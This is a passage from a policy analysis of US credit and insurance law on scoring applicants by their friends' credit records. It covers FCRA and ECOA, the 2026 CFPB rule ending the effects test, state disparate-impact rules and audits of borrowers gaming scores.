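The ban may well prevent an applicant from getting a loan if she has no bank statements and her relatives are reliable but unwilling or unable to act as guarantors. Nobody has measured how many such people there are in the EU, and the lenders who could have counted them are no longer allowed to use the data. A case-by-case rule might serve her better, but each refused borrower would have to prove that a secret score had treated her unfairly, and most would never learn that data about their friends had affected it. A more modest change would be an exception for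 supervised trials, in which the friends had agreed to take part and the loans were funded with extra money. These trials would produce the evidence that both sides lack.

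## United States law: discrimination rules and explanations instead of a ban

No federal law in the United States forbids lenders to judge applicants by their friends' credit scores, but lenders that do so must comply with laws that Congress wrote to address other problems. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 controls who may see a person's credit file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids discrimination and requires lenders to explain their refusals.

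### Getting the friends' files

The applicant from the first section scores 760, her five friends average 620, and the lender's minimum is 650. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau may release a report for a credit decision only if the transaction involves the person the report describes. The lender may see the applicant's file because she has asked it for a loan. Her friends have not asked for one, so the lender has no lawful purpose for seeing their files and would itself break the law by obtaining them.

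The friends could sue, and for a wilful breach the Act allows each of them $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss. A lender that obtained five friends' files for each of 10,000 applicants would risk $5 million to $50 million in damages.

The lender can lawfully get a friend's file from the bureau with the friend's written permission. A scheme in which friends agree to vouch for an applicant would therefore be legal in the United States, but the EU's ban would prohibit it if the lender found the friends' details on a social network.

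The lender can also use its own records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not treat a company's records of its own dealings with a customer as a credit report, so a large bank could look up how an applicant's friends had repaid their loans from the same bank. Unlike the Act, European law would require the bank to have a separate justification for using those records to judge somebody else.

The law is least clear when a lender buys a finished score. A company that gathers information about people and sells it for credit decisions is a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, with the same duties as Experian or Equifax. The FTC applied this to online profiles in 2012, when the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had sold profiles to employers without following the Act. A score about the applicant is a report on her, so the lender may buy it. But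 the Act deals mainly with the release of reports, and it is unclear whether it allows the scoring company to use her friends' files to calculate the score. The lender would see only an average, though even that can reveal a friend's score.

### Errors in a friend's file

People can ask a credit bureau to correct their own file, but not a friend's. The bureau must normally investigate within 30 days, free of charge.

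Suppose the friend who scores 560 has someone else's unpaid debts on his record, and would otherwise score 710. Correcting the mistake would raise the average to 650, and the applicant would get her loan. She has no right to see his file, so she can't find the mistake. He can find it, but he hasn't applied for anything and has no reason to look.

The FTC told Congress in 2012 that about 5 per cent of consumers had an error in a credit report serious enough to make them pay more for a loan. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five friends has such an error is about 23 per cent. An error of 100 points in one friend's score would move the average of the five by only 20, but an applicant near the minimum score could still be refused a loan because of it.

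She has a better chance of correcting a false connection. If a scoring company has recorded a stranger as her friend, she can dispute the entry because it is in her own file.

### Intention and effect

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. The list does not include social class or having friends who pay late, so a lender may refuse someone because her friends pay late unless the refusal also amounts to discrimination on one of the listed grounds.

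*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a listed trait. A lender that set a minimum credit score of 650 for white applicants and 680 for black applicants would be doing this openly. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, the listed traits also include those of people with whom an applicant associates. A lender that marked a white woman down because her friends were black would be breaking the law, whatever her friends' credit scores.

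A rule has a *disparate impact* if it ignores race but has worse results for one racial group. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact claims under the name "effects test". A borrower first had to show that the rule hurt a protected group disproportionately. The lender could then defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if a rule with less unequal effects could reasonably have met that need just as well.

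An invented example shows how well a friends' average score would work. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. Scores average 700 in group A and 660 in group B, and about two-thirds of the people in each group score within 80 points of their group's average. The lender approves anyone at or above 680. Everyone has five friends, who are chosen at random except for which group they belong to.

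| What the lender looks at | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own score | 599 | 401 | 67% |
| Friends' average, four of the five friends from the applicant's group | 631 | 369 | 58% |
| Friends' average, all five from the applicant's group | 712 | 288 | 40% |

All three rules approve 1,000 people. Using the friends' average widens the gap because averages vary less than individual scores. Many people in group B score above 680, but few have five friends whose average is above 680. The gap narrows as more friendships cross group lines. With these numbers, it falls below the gap from using people's own scores once fewer than about 72 per cent of their friends come from their own group. The Facebook data measured only indirectly how far American friendships are sorted by race. If friends also resembled each other in ways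 unrelated to their group, their averages would vary more and the gap would be smaller.

Group B also does badly on its own scores. In 1978 American employment regulators issued guidelines that treated a selection rate below 80 per cent of the best group's as a warning sign, and group B's 67 per cent is well below that. Lenders have still been able to defend ordinary credit scores, because a person's own past repayments are good evidence of how they will repay, and it is hard to name a substitute that works as well and treats the groups more equally.

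A friends' average would be much harder to defend. The borrower could argue that a score based on their own record is a fairer alternative, and cite the phone-call and Prosper studies, in which data on ties added almost nothing to a good model of that record. The lender would have its best case with applicants whose finances it can't see, but the borrower could ask why it hadn't requested bank statements.

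### The federal rule since July 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has written Regulation B since 2011, proposed in November 2025 to drop the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the change, and adopted it as proposed. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

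The CFPB's argument is mainly about wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, relying heavily on that law's language about the consequences of actions. The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits. It also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims may push lenders to consider race when designing policies and discourage cheaper or newer methods.

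Opponents answer that Congress made its meaning clear in 1976. A Senate report on that year's amendments said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and the Federal Reserve relied on such reports when it adopted the effects test. The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot add what the statute leaves out. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA.

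Under the new rule, a neutral-looking criterion is still illegal if it works as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or harming people because of that trait. A lender that chose friends' scores to keep black applicants out would break the rule, but one that chose them to predict repayment and then learned that they shut out more black applicants probably would not. In a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the proxy rule in the same way, a borrower would need evidence of that intent, such as an incriminating e-mail.

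The change also gives lenders less reason to test their models. Under the old rule, a lender had to worry about the results in the table even if it meant no harm. Outside mortgage lending, most lenders may not ask applicants their race, so they test their models by estimating it, for example from surnames and addresses. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that such testing is still lawful.

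The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in Washington on 27 May, argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of practice by Congress, regulators and courts. A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, names them as the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers. No ruling had been reported in either case by early December.

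ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. If a court strikes this rule down, a lender that began averaging friends' scores after July 2026 could therefore still have some protection from federal claims about the effects of that practice.

The same rule narrows *special purpose credit programmes*, which let lenders favour groups who would otherwise go without credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, and must give written evidence that the programme is necessary. The rule still allows the kind of programme that Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz proposed, open to anybody without a credit score. Lacking a credit history is not a protected trait, so a lender can base a programme on it without special permission. The CFPB also gives credit inexperience as an example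 of a need that new products might meet. An American lender could lawfully run the supervised trial of friends' data that the EU directive prevents, if the friends signed to allow the release of their files.

### What states and housing law still require

The CFPB's rule covers only ECOA. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists New Jersey, Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois among the states whose regulators can still act against discriminatory effects under state law.

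New Jersey has the most detailed rules. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, five weeks after the CFPB announced its proposal. The rules explain how the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending, applies to neutral practices with unequal effects. They create no new liability, according to the state attorney general's announcement, reprinted by Insider NJ as *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025). The state law protects more groups than ECOA does, according to Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026).

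Earlier New Jersey guidance on automated decisions would be especially hard for a friends' score to satisfy. According to *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting*, a newsletter from Cobalt Intelligence, which sells data to lenders, the guidance bars a tool with a legitimate purpose if a less discriminatory alternative exists, even one that takes somewhat more labour, time and money. The lender in the example above would already have an alternative in the applicant's own score.

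The Massachusetts case in that newsletter's title concerned a practice close to scoring people by their contacts. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. One claim concerned a variable in its scoring model, the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The attorney general said that this variable disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants. Applicants may never have met the former students who defaulted, and they could do nothing about those students' debts. Earnest denied wrongdoing and no court ruled on the theory, but the case shows that a state will pursue a lender for scoring applicants by the defaults of others who attended the same college.

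New York's financial regulator announced in May 2026 that it would keep applying disparate impact, as Ballard Spahr's *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains In Effect* (2026) reported. A national lender that wants a single scoring model will therefore probably still have to test it for unequal effects. A lender that works only in states without such laws doesn't have the same reason to test, so an applicant's protection now depends heavily on where she lives.

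### What an honest refusal would say

The CFPB did not change the duty to explain refusals. A lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary also requires the lender to give the real reason even if the applicant may not see how that reason relates to repaying a loan.

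An honest notice to the applicant who scores 760 might read, "The average credit score of your five friends is 620. We require 650." The lender can give less detail, because the commentary does not require it to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Credit scores of friends" might be enough, but "insufficient credit references", a phrase lenders often use, would not be, because it hides the reason.

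This notice tells the borrower that her friends' scores must rise by a combined 150 points. She could ask five people to improve their credit or replace the friend whose score is 560, but unlike a borrower whose notice cites late payments, she could not fix the problem by managing her own debts better. Even a vague notice reveals that her friends have poor credit, which conflicts with their privacy, as explanations under European law would.

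The CFPB warned years ago that data on people's social circles may be unrelated to their own financial conduct, and that using such data could make it harder for them to improve their credit standing. *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data* (Kesari and Verstraete, 2025) quotes a 2023 Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing that reported this warning. The warning was not a rule, so a lender could ignore it without breaking any law.

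### A "nexus" with creditworthiness

American regulators have also tried to say more generally which unusual data a lender should use. Most say the data should have a *nexus*, or connection, with creditworthiness. Kesari and Verstraete, two law professors writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, found that nearly every official and industry body described this nexus with a different adjective, and that the adjectives seemed to reflect different concerns. None of these statements is a formal rule. The last column of the table below applies each one to a friends' average.

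| Nexus | Who used the term | What it seems to be about | Would a friends' average pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks | Simplicity | Perhaps: the arithmetic is easy, but the records are other people's |
| Obvious | A Federal Reserve official | Intuition | Yes, to anyone who believes people resemble their friends |
| Sufficient | The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision | Unequal effects on protected groups | Doubtful |
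| Logical | An FTC official | Judging people as members of a group | Probably not |
| Close | Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group | Unequal effects on protected groups | Doubtful |
| Significant | The law firm Goodwin Procter | Consistent scores | Unclear |

Kesari and Verstraete expect courts to take these differences in wording seriously. In a 2012 case about an injured oil worker, the Supreme Court required a "substantial nexus" between the injury and work at sea. Justice Scalia complained that the phrase was indeterminate. He looked for its meaning only in earlier cases that used the same adjective, and found that even those concerned taxes and did not help. On that approach, a lender that passed a "logical" nexus test could not be sure of passing a "sufficient" nexus test.

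The regulators do agree on examples of data they favor, such as rent, utility bills and the money going in and out of a bank account. The CFPB once distinguished such data from education, occupation and social media use, which it considered less related to a person's finances. Kesari and Verstraete object that the line is blurred, because one can infer a good deal about a person's income from their occupation.

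### Why a good story is a poor test

Kesari and Verstraete object to nexus tests mainly because the tests favor data that come with a plausible story. A machine-learning model may find a pattern nobody would have guessed, such as a link between repayment and what people eat for breakfast. Somebody can always supply a reason afterward, for example that coffee drinkers are more alert and so remember their bills, but that reason may have nothing to do with why the pattern exists. Kesari and Verstraete want regulators to test whether a variable predicts repayment and how its use affects people, instead of relying on whether the connection feels right.

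Friends' scores support their argument, though they do not use this example. Judging borrowers by the company they keep is intuitive, but friends' records have added little wherever researchers could compare them with a good model of a person's own conduct. The length of someone's phone calls at night has no obvious link with credit-card debt, but it was among the useful variables in the phone-call study. A regulator relying on intuition would have allowed friends' records and barred the call data, even though the call data was stronger evidence.

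They also consider fairness, using the example of medical debt. The CFPB decided in January 2025 to keep this debt out of credit reports, though a federal court in Texas struck the rule down six months later. Many people think it unfair that an illness should keep someone from getting a loan, even though medical debt may well predict default. They argue that the public can make this kind of judgement only if it understands roughly why a variable predicts repayment. That gives intuition a smaller role than a nexus test does. It also leaves open whether an applicant should be held responsible for her friends' debts, which testing cannot settle even if their records turned out to predict hers very well.

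They also cite the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who argues that regulators should examine a model's results because vetting its inputs will never achieve the purpose of disparate-impact law. The approval table above takes this approach, showing the widening gap without anyone having to decide whether friendship is a proxy for race. The federal rule has since moved in the other direction and focuses on a lender's reasons for choosing an input.

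### Judging gaming by its harm

Kesari and Verstraete use "gaming" in much the same sense as earlier sections. Their examples include a policyholder who straps a step counter to a dog to earn an insurance discount, and parents who add a child to an old credit card. They argue that gaming matters when it does harm, especially when it leads people to borrow money they cannot repay. A regulator should therefore find out whether gaming happens and whether it hurts borrowers.

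When a lender scores applicants by their friends' average, the same gaming can have different results. The applicant who scores 760 can get her loan by replacing one friend. She would almost certainly repay it, so her gaming corrects the lender's mistake. Someone who scores 540 and makes the same swap may end up with a debt she can't manage.

A lender could measure whether gaming does harm if it kept applicants' earlier lists of friends. Suppose it approves 1,000 people, expects 4 per cent of them to default, and finds that 100 of them changed their friends shortly before applying. The score predicts four defaults among those 100. If 12 default, gaming accounts for about eight bad loans, and the lender can decide whether to stop counting recent friendships or drop the score. If only four default, the gaming has done no measurable harm to borrowers or the lender.

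Kesari and Verstraete propose that lenders run such "gameability" audits alongside their checks for accuracy and bias, and repeat them because people learn how a score works. They would also let lenders explain a variable after the fact, because data with no obvious link to repayment are harder to game. But lenders must give applicants specific reasons, which would eventually reveal such data. Kesari and Verstraete also cite work by Cofone and Strandburg suggesting that gaming is rarer than lenders fear.

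When a score uses data about friends, their test counts harm to borrowers but not to the friends they drop. To detect that harm, the auditor would need data on people who never dealt with the lender, to check whether those with poor credit lose friends faster after the lender starts using the score.

### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

Some states have gone further with insurers than with lenders. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using "external consumer data" in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. The term means information from outside an insurer's traditional sources, including credit scores, social media habits and purchasing habits, so it would cover a score based on a driver's friends.

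The law defines unfair discrimination through a kind of disparate-impact test. Using data is unfair if the data correlate with a protected trait, their use leads to disproportionately bad results for the group, and the harm exceeds what the data's link with insurance costs can justify. If friends' accident records correctly predict that one group will cost an insurer 4 per cent more, but using them raises the group's premiums by 10 per cent, the extra 6 points would be hard to defend. The law does not require proof that the insurer meant to discriminate.

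Colorado is applying the law to one type of insurance at a time. Life insurers have had to follow its rules on managing such data since November 2023, and an amended regulation extended those rules to car and health insurers in October 2025. These insurers must keep an inventory of the outside data and models they use, test for unfair discrimination and give senior managers responsibility for the results.

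New York's financial regulator reached a similar position in July 2024 without a new statute, by interpreting existing law for insurers. An insurer that uses outside data to accept or price customers should be able to show a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between each variable and the risk it insures. It should also check for disproportionate effects on protected groups and, if it finds them, look for a less discriminatory alternative. This standard combines the statistical evidence that Kesari and Verstraete want with the plausible explanation they distrust. An insurer could easily explain why friends' accident records would be relevant, but the records might still fail the statistical test.

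New York also expects an insurer that turns down a customer to tell the customer which information it relied on and where that information came from. An insurer that bought a score from another company can't use the seller's secret formula as a reason to withhold this information.
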